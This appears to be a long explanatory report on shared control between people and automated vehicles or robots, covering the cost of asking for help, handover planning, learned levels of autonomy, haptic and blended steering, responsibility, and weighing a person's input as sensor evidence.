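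A strong semi-autonomous system always stays in a safe state, even if people respond late or make mistakes, as long as they respond eventually. Any other type II system is weak. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of people's behavior is. For example, a car that can wait safely for ten minutes is strong if help always comes within five minutes, but weak if help sometimes takes an hour.

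Zilberstein proposes that the planner should first keep the machine in a live state and only then minimise cost. This order prevents the planner from accepting a dead end to save an operator some time. Among the safe options, it must still decide whether asking a question is worth the cost.

### The break-even price of a question

Suppose a car has to decide whether an object in its lane is safe to drive over. The machine's chance of getting this wrong is p_m, a person's is p_h, and a mistake does harm L. Asking has an interaction cost c, measured in the same units as the harm. If the car decides alone, the expected cost is p_m × L. If it asks, the expected cost is c + p_h × L. Asking is therefore better when

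c < (p_m − p_h) × L.

With the invented values p_m = 0.02, p_h = 0.005 and L = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.015 × 1,000 = 15. The car should ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 15.

| | Normal hour, c = 5 | Long queue, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of deciding alone | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of asking | 5 + 5 = 10 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| Better choice | Ask | Decide alone |

Whether a car should ask for help depends on the person's error rate as well as the machine's. If a person looking at the same blurred picture would also be wrong 2 percent of the time, the car should not ask, however little effort the help takes. Yet Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, note that many "ask for help" methods request a person whenever the machine's uncertainty passes a hand-tuned threshold. Such a threshold does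 not account for whether the person would do better.

The harm from a mistake matters as much as the probabilities. If a mistake is ten times as harmful, the break-even value of c rises from 15 to 150, so the car should still ask when c is 20. In a surge of requests like the one during San Francisco's power cut, a fleet that followed this rule would drop its low-stakes questions first and keep asking about school buses.

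### From one question to a whole journey

A car makes many decisions on a journey, and one choice can change which questions come up later. Planners describe this with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the car can be in), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the cost of each action. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state so that the expected total cost is as low as possible. That cost, V, satisfies

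V(state) = the minimum, over all actions, of [cost of the action + expected V(next state)].

Asking for help is simply one of the actions, with its own cost and its own probable results.

Suppose a delivery van can take a 10-minute route with roadworks where it will need an operator's help, or a 13-minute route that it can drive alone. If the planner counts the help as equivalent to 2 minutes of driving, the shorter route totals 12 minutes and the van should take it. If a queue raises that figure to 5, the total is 15, and the van should take the longer route and avoid asking. The single-question rule can't produce this saving because it applies only once the van has reached the roadworks.

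### Handing over to a driver who may not respond

In a Markov decision process, the planner always has access to the current state, but a car cannot directly measure whether its driver is paying attention. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds observations that give imperfect evidence about the state. The planner keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after each observation.

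Suppose, as an invented example, that a car starts with a 50 percent belief that the driver is attentive, and sounds a chime. Attentive drivers look up 90 percent of the time and distracted ones 30 percent. If the driver looks up, the belief rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. If not, it falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or about 13 percent, and a stronger warning may be worth the annoyance.

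Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, use a POMDP for a car that can drive itself only on some roads and has to hand over before it reaches the others. The model has these parts:

- The state includes the time left, the last message the car sent and the condition of the driver.
- The actions are the messages the car can send, plus aborting the handover.
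- The observations come from imperfect sensors that monitor the driver.
- The messages should get the driver's attention without causing too much annoyance, so sounding every alarm at once is not automatically the best policy.

If the handover fails, the car aborts it by pulling over to the side of the road. The model assumes traded control.

A second planner chooses the route using a road map and records who is driving on each stretch. The researchers solve the handover model in advance for different scenarios and give the route planner the resulting chances of success, so it can allow for the possibility that a driver may fail to take over before a particular junction. Wray and colleagues tested the combined model on road data from ten cities.

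Their safety guarantee depends on the car always being able to abort safely. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. After a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to the scene. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the traffic lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

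A car in that position is still in a live state, because it can finish its journey once someone helps. But the definition leaves out the harm to other people. A planner could account for it by giving each stopping place its own penalty, with a higher one for blocking a lane near an emergency than for pulling into a parking bay.

### Learning where help is needed

Engineers rarely know in advance exactly which situations a machine can handle. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns this from people's reactions and chooses one of four levels of autonomy for every action. The table gives the share of actions at each level in a simulation of a robot that repeatedly made the same delivery across a campus.

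| Level | What the person does | Feedback the system can receive | Share in first trip | After 25 trips | After 150 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None | 12.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Override or no reaction | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
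| Unsupervised | Nothing | None | 41.7% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The system uses the feedback to estimate how likely a person is to approve, reject or override each action in each situation. It then calculates which level has the lowest expected cost, including the person's time. An action that people nearly always approve becomes a candidate for less supervision. If people often reject an action, time is wasted because the robot stays where it is after each rejection, so having a person do it from the start may lower the expected cost.

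If the system has no permission to use a level, it must ask a person to allow it before it can learn what happens there. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration". They recommend tight initial permissions where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones on a quiet motorway.

Their driving simulation shows why permissions have to depend on the situation. A car must enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it pulls out, it may either request approval or hand over control. Once it is in the oncoming lane, it cannot safely stop to wait for an answer, so it can no longer request approval, and a person has to be ready to override it.

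The delivery robot needed about 275 feedback signals to choose the lowest-cost level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter on its trip, and about 375 when the start and end points were random. The car needed fewer than 60 to do this in close to 90 percent of all the situations in its model, and it eventually passed the obstacle without supervision.

Basich and colleagues also proved that the system will eventually find the lowest-cost levels if it gets enough experience of every situation and the person's reactions are consistent and follow a fixed pattern. But even a consistent person's answers can look random in the system's data. In their example, a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and its sensors do not distinguish the two kinds. Its supervisor correctly approves one kind and rejects the other, but the robot's data cannot account for the difference, so the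 robot will keep depending on help.

"Competence" in this research therefore describes the machine and the supervisor together. If an overcautious supervisor rejects actions that the machine could perform well, the machine will learn to do less on its own.

### Operators who are busy or inattentive

In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) criticise the 2020 model for treating the person as a "stationary black box oracle". Their replacement includes each operator's condition, such as whether they are busy, tired or on a poor connection. It also includes circumstances that affect the whole fleet, such as the weather and how many other vehicles need help.

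In their simulated delivery service, a local operator can help with anything but is sometimes busy, while a remote operator is always available but less consistent and less able to take control. The price of the local operator's time rises with demand from other vehicles, as c does in a queue. Vehicles requested help about twice as often under the older model as under the new one. But the new model assumes that the car always has accurate information about the operators' condition, which is plausible for whether they are busy but much less so for whether they are tired.

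A person's state can also depend on what the machine has done before. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on software agents, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) include the person's engagement and responsiveness in the state that the planner predicts. If engagement is falling, the machine might delay an action, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, and the planner compares how each choice would affect the person's ability to help later. A car might therefore ask a question that doesn't justify the interruption by itself, because it keeps the driver ready for a harder one.

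A longer paper by the same group, *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026), includes a worked example with three bridges. The person is short-sighted and, left alone, takes a safe bridge with a small payoff. The robot plans further ahead and, left alone, takes a bridge worth about 120. A third bridge is worth about 132, but only if the robot recommends it and the person, who can cross it at lower cost, does the driving. If the person rejects the advice, they take the safe bridge, worth 16.6. Advising is better than letting the robot act alone when the probability of acceptance, ρ, satisfies

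132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ) > 120,

which means that ρ must be above about 0.90. At an acceptance rate of 95 percent, advice is worth about 126. If inattention cuts the rate to 20 percent, it is worth about 40, and the robot should act alone.

In the paper's simulations, the planner's best advice also changed with the person's attention. Near one bridge, it recommended crossing when attention was high and moving away at lower levels. The quality of a suggestion thus depends partly on whether the person is likely to follow it and can carry it out.

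### Written rules for who drives

A designer can also specify directly who should drive. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, propose this in a framework that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. One rule transfers control to the automation when the driver's measured fatigue exceeds a limit, and another gives control to the driver when the car's vision system is faulty. A software "delegator" applies the rules before either acts and assigns the driving to the person, the automation or both.

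In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) trained a software manager to choose between a human and an automated driver in simulated traffic. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns through trial, error and reward. A learned manager can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down, but an explicit rule is easier to correct and to inspect after a crash.

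The two rules conflict if the driver is exhausted and the camera has failed. Neither the human nor the automation is then fit to drive, so the designer needs a further rule, probably one that stops the car. A fixed fatigue limit is also crude, because a driver slightly over it may still be safer than automation in heavy snow. Comparing their error rates would show this. Rules can exclude unacceptable options, and the price calculation can then choose among the rest. Competence-aware systems already do this through their permissions.

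Scaraggi and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and report no driving tests. Their fatigue rule allows the automation to take control away from a person, whereas Basich and colleagues assume that the human always has final authority. Zilberstein would let a strong system override human actions that lead to a dead end. A planning model can estimate who is more likely to be right, but law and design policy have to settle whether a driver may persist in a mistake.

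### Knowing one's own error rate

The rule for asking depends on p_m, the car's error rate, and a car that makes confident mistakes will underestimate it. If the car in the invented example estimates its error rate at 0.004 instead of the true 0.02, it appears more reliable than the person. Under the rule, it then never asks for help, even if asking carries no penalty.

Rigter and colleagues point out that most planning methods assume that the performance of both person and machine is known, although it may be unknown or change over time. Their own method learns this performance during operation, but serious errors are rare, so learning their frequency takes a lot of experience. Even if all 60 signals in Basich and colleagues' driving simulation had been approvals of the same action in the same situation, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, whereas the result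 in the invented example depended on a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

The person giving approval can also be wrong. The agent in Austin told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals when it did. A system that learned from such answers would have recorded this mistake as evidence that it was safe to pass the bus.

### Who sets the prices

Designers choose c and L, and different choices can reverse a result. Mahmud and colleagues compared several planners in a simulation where a drone takes photographs and can ask an operator for help. The last column of the table recalculates their results as if the operator's time cost a third as much.

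| Planner | Task reward | Cost of operator's time | Net result | Net result at a third of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cost of the operator's time | 286 | 178 | 107 | 226 |
| 2020 competence-aware model | 260 | 144 | 116 | 212 |
| 2023 model with operators' condition | 213 | 24 | 188 | 204 |

The 2023 model wins easily at the original price, even though it does worst at the task itself, but the order reverses at the lower price. The recalculation is a little unfair to the two competence-aware models, which would ask for more help if it were cheaper. Still, a claim that a planner is "better" means little unless we know the price put on the operator's time.

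Designers can also put off deciding how much weight to give human effort. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) treats human effort as a separate objective and looks for policies that cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another. A company or regulator could then see how much safety each extra hour of operator time would add, though someone would still have to choose among the policies.

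### Simulated people and real ones

Most of these results come from simulated people who follow probabilities a programmer set. Real drivers put off answering, misread the question, or take much longer than average to respond, as the takeover experiments found. Some recent models include human limitations; *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), for example, gives its simulated driver noisy perception and delayed reactions.

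Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, fitted a POMDP to data from 39 people. They played an online game in which a car drove itself but sometimes needed them to identify an object within four seconds. Doing arithmetic at the same time slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds on average and reduced the share of correct answers by 7 percent. Distracted players answered 154 milliseconds faster if the car had asked them a practice question about the previous object ten seconds earlier.

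This supports the idea that a question can be worth asking for its effect on attention. The gain was small, though, equal to less than 5 metres of travel at 108 kilometres an hour, and it appeared only when players were distracted. A driver who got practice questions all day might start to ignore them, and a ten-minute game is too short to test this.

The most encouraging test with real people used a walking robot. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on simulated missions to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve, which are roughly the two sides of the rule for asking. Twenty participants then supervised a real robot exploring outdoors while they also checked its photographs of objects. In different sessions they had no alerts, alerts from a simple rule that detected when the robot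 was stuck or making no progress, or alerts from the learned policy.

The learned policy reduced the average number of alerts in a ten-minute session from 17.0 to 10.7. The share that led to a useful intervention rose from 47 to 63 percent. The robot explored 14 percent more ground than with the simple rule, and participants reported a lower workload. They did not trust the robot more or find the alerts more useful, perhaps because an alert is easier to understand when the robot has visibly stopped.

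The policy thus worked with real people, even though its simulated users had always responded at once. But more than a third of its alerts did not lead to a useful intervention. A robot that gets no answer can usually stand still until somebody notices, while a car in traffic may need the answer within seconds.

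## Shared steering: two controllers on one wheel

A car that prompts its driver for information or hands over the wheel has to wait for a response, which may come late or never. A hybrid design avoids the handover by having the driver and the automation steer at the same time, so the driver's knowledge enters the control loop continuously through the steering wheel.

The word "hybrid" was in use by 1997, when *A Hybrid Human-Computer Autonomous Vehicle Architecture* (Bayouth, Nourbakhsh and Thorpe, 1997) applied it to a vehicle architecture (the plan of how a system's parts fit together) that combined a person with a computer. The best-known analogy for the idea is horse riding, described in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA report by Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003). The report compares a cyclist and a mounted policeman crossing a crowded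 park. The cyclist has to stop to read a map, while the policeman can look around and talk to people as he rides, because the horse avoids trees and pedestrians by itself and he can feel what it is doing through the reins and the saddle.

The rider can also vary how much to leave to the horse. On a tight rein, as in dressage, the rider directs the horse closely. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own way while the rider ropes cattle, but the rider still feels every change of direction and can shorten the reins at any moment. Flemisch and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for cars and aircraft, with a motorised control stick that would give the person more direct control when gripped more firmly. If the person gave no direction, the vehicle would try to reach a safe state, for instance by stopping.

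The report qualified its comparison between a car and a horse, noting that riding takes a lot of training and that horses need watching even on routine outings. They also differ in a way that matters after Tempe. A horse on a loose rein will not normally walk into a person, whereas a car avoids only what its software has recognised as being in the way. The report left open what turns out to be the hardest part of the design, which is whether the person and the machine should ever contribute equally or whether one should always have more control.

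### Steering by force

In haptic shared control ("haptic" refers to touch and force), a motor turns the same steering wheel that the driver is holding. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, published an early version in 2005. Their software picked a point on the centre line 10 metres ahead and worked out the wheel angle that would take the car there. The motor then pulled the wheel towards that angle like a light spring:

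motor torque = 1.2 × (desired angle − actual angle),

with torque, or turning force, in newton metres and angles in radians. A driver who held the wheel 10 degrees away from the desired angle felt a pull of about 0.2 newton metres. The pull grew with the angle up to a limit of 0.82 newton metres, which it reached at about 39 degrees. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is like a 440-gram weight hanging from the rim. Any driver could overpower it without pressing a button first, and the motor went on pulling in the meantime.

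The force on the wheel carries information in both directions. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and how strongly, without looking at a display. The software can measure how the driver's resistance moves the wheel. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares this to two people moving a piece of furniture. Drivers take more control by gripping harder and tensing their arms, and give some up by relaxing while still holding the wheel.

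The system boundary in shared steering has to include the driver's arms, because their stiffness affects the wheel's position. Nobody has to wait for an answer, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel and push against the motor whenever it pulls the wrong way.

### Blending two commands

The other mechanism is blended control, in which a computer reads the driver's command, calculates its own and sends the vehicle a mixture:

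u = a·u_h + (1 − a)·u_m.

Here u_h is the human's command, u_m the machine's, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the driver steers alone, and at a = 0 the automation does. The review *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) calls this indirect shared control when the computer sits between the steering wheel and the road wheels. It suits steer-by-wire cars, where the steering wheel only sends a signal. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on robotic arms for disabled people, where the same formula appears.

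Blending works when the two commands are close together. If the driver steers 4 degrees left and the machine 6, an equal mixture of 5 is probably fine. It fails when there are two good answers with a bad one between them. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. The driver steers 10 degrees left to get round it and the machine steers 10 degrees right. With a = 0.5,

u = 0.5 × (10 left) + 0.5 × (10 right) = 0,

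and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Each plan was safe alone. A small change in the weight doesn't help much, since a = 0.6 produces only 2 degrees left, which may just mean hitting the obstacle off-centre.

The driver's natural reaction, steering harder against the machine, can make things worse. If the car averages the two inputs equally and the machine is steering 10 degrees right, the driver has to steer 30 degrees left to get 10 degrees left. If the machine then switches to 10 degrees left, the average jumps to 20 degrees left, twice the target of either one.

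### Getting round the obstacle

A haptic wheel does not solve this automatically. A tensed arm behaves roughly like a spring, so the wheel settles where the two pulls balance. If k_h and k_m are the stiffness of the driver's arms and of the motor, and θ_h and θ_m are the angles they are pulling towards, then (leaving out the forces from the tyres)

wheel angle = (k_h·θ_h + k_m·θ_m) ÷ (k_h + k_m).

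This is the blending formula again, with a = k_h ÷ (k_h + k_m). Two equally stiff springs, one pulling toward 10 degrees left and the other toward 10 degrees right, leave the wheel in the middle.

The advantage is that the driver feels the disagreement as it begins and can change the weight by tensing the arms. Arms four times as stiff as the motor give a = 0.8, and the car steers 6 degrees left. The driver can also keep pushing until the wheel reaches the full 10 degrees. Holding it there against Griffiths and Gillespie's motor would take only about 0.42 newton metres of torque. In a blended system without force feedback, the driver finds out about the disagreement only by seeing that the car fails to turn.

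Better planning can end the struggle sooner. The automation that Bhardwaj and colleagues built recalculates its path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current wheel angle. Once the driver has pushed the wheel to the left, passing the obstacle on the left will often become easier, and the motor will start to help. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues describe this kind of agreement as arbitration, "a fast negotiation" over the manoeuvre rather than a switch from one controller to the other. The driver and the automation would first agree on left or right, and only then share the steering. In *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues use software that looks for the safe path closest to the driver's command instead of averaging. If the driver steers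 10 degrees left and that clears the obstacle, the software leaves the angle unchanged.

A designer can also let the weight vary. In the systems that Farhadi and colleagues review, the machine's share may rise as its estimate of the person's intent becomes more certain, or as an obstacle gets closer. In the example, a weight based on distance could fall from a = 0.8 to a = 0.2 while the driver is already swerving left, which would change the mixture from 6 degrees left, through zero, to 6 degrees right. Variable weights help only if the software chooses a direction early and keeps to it.

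### Measuring a disagreement

Software can detect opposing forces directly. Nguyen, Rath and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness*, multiply the driver's torque by the automation's and add up the result over a short period:

cooperativeness = ∫ (driver torque × automation torque) dt.

The product of the driver's torque and the motor's torque is positive when both turn the wheel the same way and negative when they oppose each other. If the driver pulls left with 2 newton metres and the motor pulls right with 1.5, the product is −3, the threshold Nguyen and colleagues chose for conflict. In a conflict, the assistance should drop to a minimum, a fifth of what the controller would otherwise apply, so that the driver dominates and the car in this example goes left at the obstacle.

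The controller was tested on a simulated winding road with a mathematical model in place of a driver. The table gives the strongest conflict between the two during the drive, and a more negative number means they pulled harder in opposite directions. The percentages are errors in the controller's assumptions about the car, such as its mass.

| Controller | Dry road, 5% error | Slippery road, 5% error | Slippery road, 25% error |
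|---|---|---|---|
| Full assistance, designed without a driver model | −9.3 | −23.6 | −23.0 |
| Full assistance, designed with a driver model | −3.4 | −15.5 | −8.2 |
| Variable assistance, designed with a driver model | −3.4 | −14.6 | −13.0 |

Nearly all the reduction in conflict came from designing the controller around a model of how drivers steer. Varying the assistance made steering a little smoother on the dry road, but it produced almost no further reduction in conflict there and increased conflict in the last column. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that variable assistance performed best overall. Little can be learned about annoyance or inattention from these results, because the driver was a mathematical model that exhibits neither.

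### Better steering with less attention

Real drivers steer more accurately when a motor helps them. Griffiths and Gillespie had 11 people steer with one hand along the centre line of a simulated road at 15 mph. Cylinders stood on the line every 20 to 80 metres. The automation could not detect them, so drivers had to steer round them against the motor's pull towards the line.

With the motor on, the drivers followed the line at least 30 percent more accurately. In a second experiment, the screen stayed blank unless drivers pressed a key for a one-second glimpse, and the motor reduced their visual demand by 29 percent. In a third, they also had to identify where a sound was coming from, and responded 18 milliseconds faster with the motor on.

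The improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, because the motor was there only to follow the line. Eighteen milliseconds is also very little, about 12 centimetres of travel at 15 mph. The more interesting result is that the extra listening task made people's lane-keeping worse without the motor but not with it. With the motor, the task also didn't affect their success in avoiding cylinders, even though the motor didn't help with that.

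People might not use the spare attention well. A driver who needs to look at the road less often can listen for sounds or read messages. The cylinders came up every 3 to 12 seconds, so the volunteers had a constant reason to stay involved, much as frequent faults kept people alert in Parasuraman's monitoring experiments. A driver on an empty motorway has no such reason, and light, reliable assistance could lead to the same over-reliance as full automation.

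Evidence from cars on sale is mildly encouraging. In the insurers' study mentioned earlier, drivers who could steer alongside the automation were less likely to say they would let go of the wheel. But the study relied on what drivers said they would do, and buyers of the two kinds of car may differ in other ways. A study that filmed drivers for several months would be a better test.

A plausible reason for the difference, though, is that some cars switch lane-centring off when the driver steers firmly enough to move away from a lorry, and the driver then has to turn it back on. Drivers who find this irritating may learn to leave the wheel alone. Engineers have long known how to avoid this problem. In *Experimental results on combined automatic lane keeping and driver's steering*, Cerone, Milanese and Regruto tested a controller whose automatic loop stays closed throughout. The driver can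 steer round something at any time, and the car returns to following its lane when the driver stops steering.

### When one of them misses the obstacle

The main safety argument for sharing a wheel is that each controller can cover for the other's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with 11 people in a simulator. On each 90-second run the car passed ten obstacles at a constant 36 km/h. Two were invisible to the driver, two to the automation, and six were visible to both. Each obstacle came into view 40 metres ahead, about four seconds before the car reached it.

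The drivers tried three ways of combining control:

- In "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel.
- In "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over.
- In haptic shared control, both steered throughout.

Autopilot, Active Safety and haptic sharing all reduced collisions with obstacles that either the driver or the automation had missed, compared with letting whichever missed them drive alone. Autopilot did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, because the driver had to notice the mistake and take over within seconds. Active Safety did worst when the driver missed one. Haptic sharing gave the best results overall.

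However, sharing control also caused occasional collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect. Opposing swerves like those in the earlier example may have caused some of these. Such collisions would matter more on a real road than in the experiment, where at least one of the two controllers could not detect four in ten obstacles, a far higher share than in ordinary driving. In a hypothetical case, a driver alone would hit 10 of 10,000 obstacles. If sharing control prevented 9 of those collisions but caused one for every 1,000 obstacles the driver would have avoided, the total would rise to about 11. A system that helped in the simulator could therefore increase collisions in ordinary traffic unless its designers made the new kind extremely rare.

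### Overtaking with a wheel that resists

The cooperativeness controller gives way when the driver resists it, and Griffiths and Gillespie's motor is too weak to overpower the driver. Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022), in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, built a system that can overpower the driver. It estimates the driver's intention from the car's position and sideways movement, and the risk from the distance to oncoming traffic. It lets the driver pull out when the road is clear, but if a car is coming, it turns the wheel back with a force that increases with the risk.

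Thirteen people used shared steering in a simulator to pass a lorry travelling at 70 km/h on a two-way road. They also drove a conventional Level 2 car whose steering assistance switched off when they applied more than 3 newton metres of torque to the wheel, and stayed off until they pressed a button. Sometimes the road was clear, and sometimes an oncoming car appeared at a long, medium or very short distance.

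| | Conventional Level 2 | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking attempts classed as safe | About 77% | About 97% |
| Near misses (under half a second from a collision) | 7 | 1 |
| Crashes with oncoming cars | 1 | 1 |
| Times the car left its lane on returning from an overtake | 6 | 0 |
| Average time for steering assistance to fade out | 0.3 s | 0.67 s |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76.3 | 80 |

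The safety results look impressive, but much of the benefit may come from having any protection against oncoming traffic, since the conventional car gave no help once the driver had pulled out. A designer could add such protection without sharing the steering the rest of the time. The researchers also asked people to cover as much distance as possible, which encourages risky overtaking. Both crashes happened after the driver had passed the lorry without keeping up enough speed, a problem that steering could not fix. The difference in usability was too small to rule out chance.

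The experiment is a good argument for sometimes letting the motor overpower the driver. If a driver pulls out in front of an oncoming car, a system that yielded to firm pressure on the wheel would allow the crash. But if a driver swerves to avoid a child whom the sensors have missed, a strong motor could steer the car back towards the child. Both drivers may push equally hard, so the system cannot use torque alone to determine which of them is right. It needs good evidence of danger before it overpowers the driver, and the sensors' failure to detect an object is weak evidence that the road is clear.

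### Losing the support

Shared steering also creates a hazard when the assistance stops. Suppose that holding a car in a bend takes 2 newton metres at the wheel, with the motor supplying 0.8 and the driver 1.2. If the motor cuts out, the wheel starts to straighten and the car runs wide until the driver supplies the full 2 newton metres, two thirds more than before. A driver who has come to rely on the motor may need a moment to understand what has changed.

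A weak motor limits this danger because the driver loses less help when it fails than with a motor strong enough to prevent a bad overtake. Slow transitions help with planned changes. Marcano and colleagues credit the longer fade-out with halving the number of times drivers strayed from their lane as they pulled out for a successful overtake. A broken wire leaves no time for a fade-out, so a strong motor would need backup power or a second motor.

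Sometimes the assistance stays on but steers the wrong way. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised wheel. They drove at 50 km/h along a country road, overtaking slower traffic. On every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them.

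Each person made four runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In the traded version, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel. It resumed gradually once the driver had eased off for a second.

With shared control, people reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a larger margin before a collision with the motorcyclist. Reaction time improved by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a large effect, but the collision margin improved by only about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two versions, which may account for part of the difference in reaction time. The amount of opposing torque did not differ measurably, so sharing the wheel did not produce the smoother cooperation the researchers had expected.

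### Who is responsible for a shared turn

The Delft study was mainly about meaningful human control, a principle with two conditions. An automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves, and responsibility for what it does should be traceable to at least one person who is aware of that responsibility. George and colleagues looked for signs of both in what participants did and how they rated each run.

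The more the driver and the motor had pulled against each other, the less people felt that the car had understood their intentions. The car was in fact following a path recorded in advance and never identified their intentions. A manufacturer could therefore make a car seem more understanding by adjusting the force in the wheel, without making it any better at identifying what the driver is trying to do. People's sense of control was also a poor guide, since they reported more of it on runs where they had reacted later. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

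Ratings of responsibility were high and did not differ between the two versions. The instructions may explain this more than the steering does, since the researchers had told all participants that the automation could cause a collision and that they had to intervene. In written comments, one person felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced certain moves, and another felt this way when traded control left them with nothing to do.

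*Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) argues that ability, authority, control and responsibility have to match. This is harder to check with shared steering than with traded control. In the Katy crash, investigators could establish that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator. With a shared wheel, the driver and the motor may both be turning it at once, and its angle shows only their combined effect. Investigators would need separate records of the driver's torque and the motor's. If those records showed the driver applying 2 newton metres in the right direction and the motor applying 3 in the wrong one, it would be hard to justify blaming the driver for the resulting turn.

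## The person as one source of information among several

With a shared steering wheel, the driver and the automation each send a command, and mixing two good commands can steer the car into an obstacle. A designer can also combine their input a step earlier, while the software is estimating where objects are. The person then supplies evidence about the road, as a camera or radar does, and the software weighs all the evidence before choosing a command.

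The US Army Research Laboratory developed the best-known version of this idea, which Marathe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2018) set out in *The Privileged Sensing Framework*. A related conference paper, *Bidirectional Communication for Effective Human-Agent Teaming* by Marathe, Schaefer and colleagues, describes the person in this framework as "a special class of sensor rather than as the absolute command arbiter". In this hybrid design, the person is inside the system boundary along with the other sensors, and the rule that combines their information determines the final decision.

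### Weighing two estimates

Suppose the car's sensors put an obstacle 40 metres ahead and the driver puts it at 46. The sensors' errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the driver's have one of 4. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

estimate = (40 ÷ 2² + 46 ÷ 4²) ÷ (1 ÷ 2² + 1 ÷ 4²) = 41.2 metres.

The sensors get 80 percent of the weight and the driver 20 percent. If drowsiness doubles the standard deviation of the driver's estimate to 8 metres, the driver's weight drops to 6 percent and the combined estimate moves to about 40.4 metres.

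The table compares this method with simpler ones. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the resulting estimate, so smaller is better.

| What the software does with the driver's estimate | Resulting estimate | Error with an alert driver | Error with a drowsy driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Accepts it as correct | 46 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Always gives it 20 percent of the weight | 41.2 m | 1.8 m | 2.3 m |
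| Adjusts the weight to the driver's state | 41.2 m if alert, 40.4 m if drowsy | 1.8 m | 1.9 m |

An alert driver's input improves the estimate even though the sensors are twice as precise. But if the system always gives that input the same weight, the combined estimate becomes worse than the sensors' alone once the driver is drowsy. This is the main argument for measuring the driver's condition as well as using their reports.

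The formula requires the two sources to make independent errors. A driver who reads the distance off the car's own display adds no information, and the software would be counting its sensors twice. Both estimates must also refer to the same object. If the driver said 90 metres, the formula would give 50, where there may be no object. With errors of this size, a gap of 6 metres is normal, but a gap of 50 almost certainly means that the driver is looking at something else.

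Yes-or-no answers can be weighed in a similar way. Suppose a robotaxi is 70 percent sure that a school bus has its signals on, and a remote agent who is right 98 percent of the time answers that they are off. The remaining chance that the signals are on is

(0.7 × 0.02) ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98),

or about 4.5 percent. If the agent is tired and right only 90 percent of the time, it is about 21 percent. In Austin, the agent's "No" in effect settled the question. A car that handled the answer as evidence would have kept some doubt, and with children nearby even 4.5 percent might justify waiting.

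### What "privileging" means

In the Army's framework, privileging a source means giving its information an advantage, a special right or an immunity when the software combines information from all sources. The privilege can depend on the particular person or machine, the task and its surroundings, or the goal.

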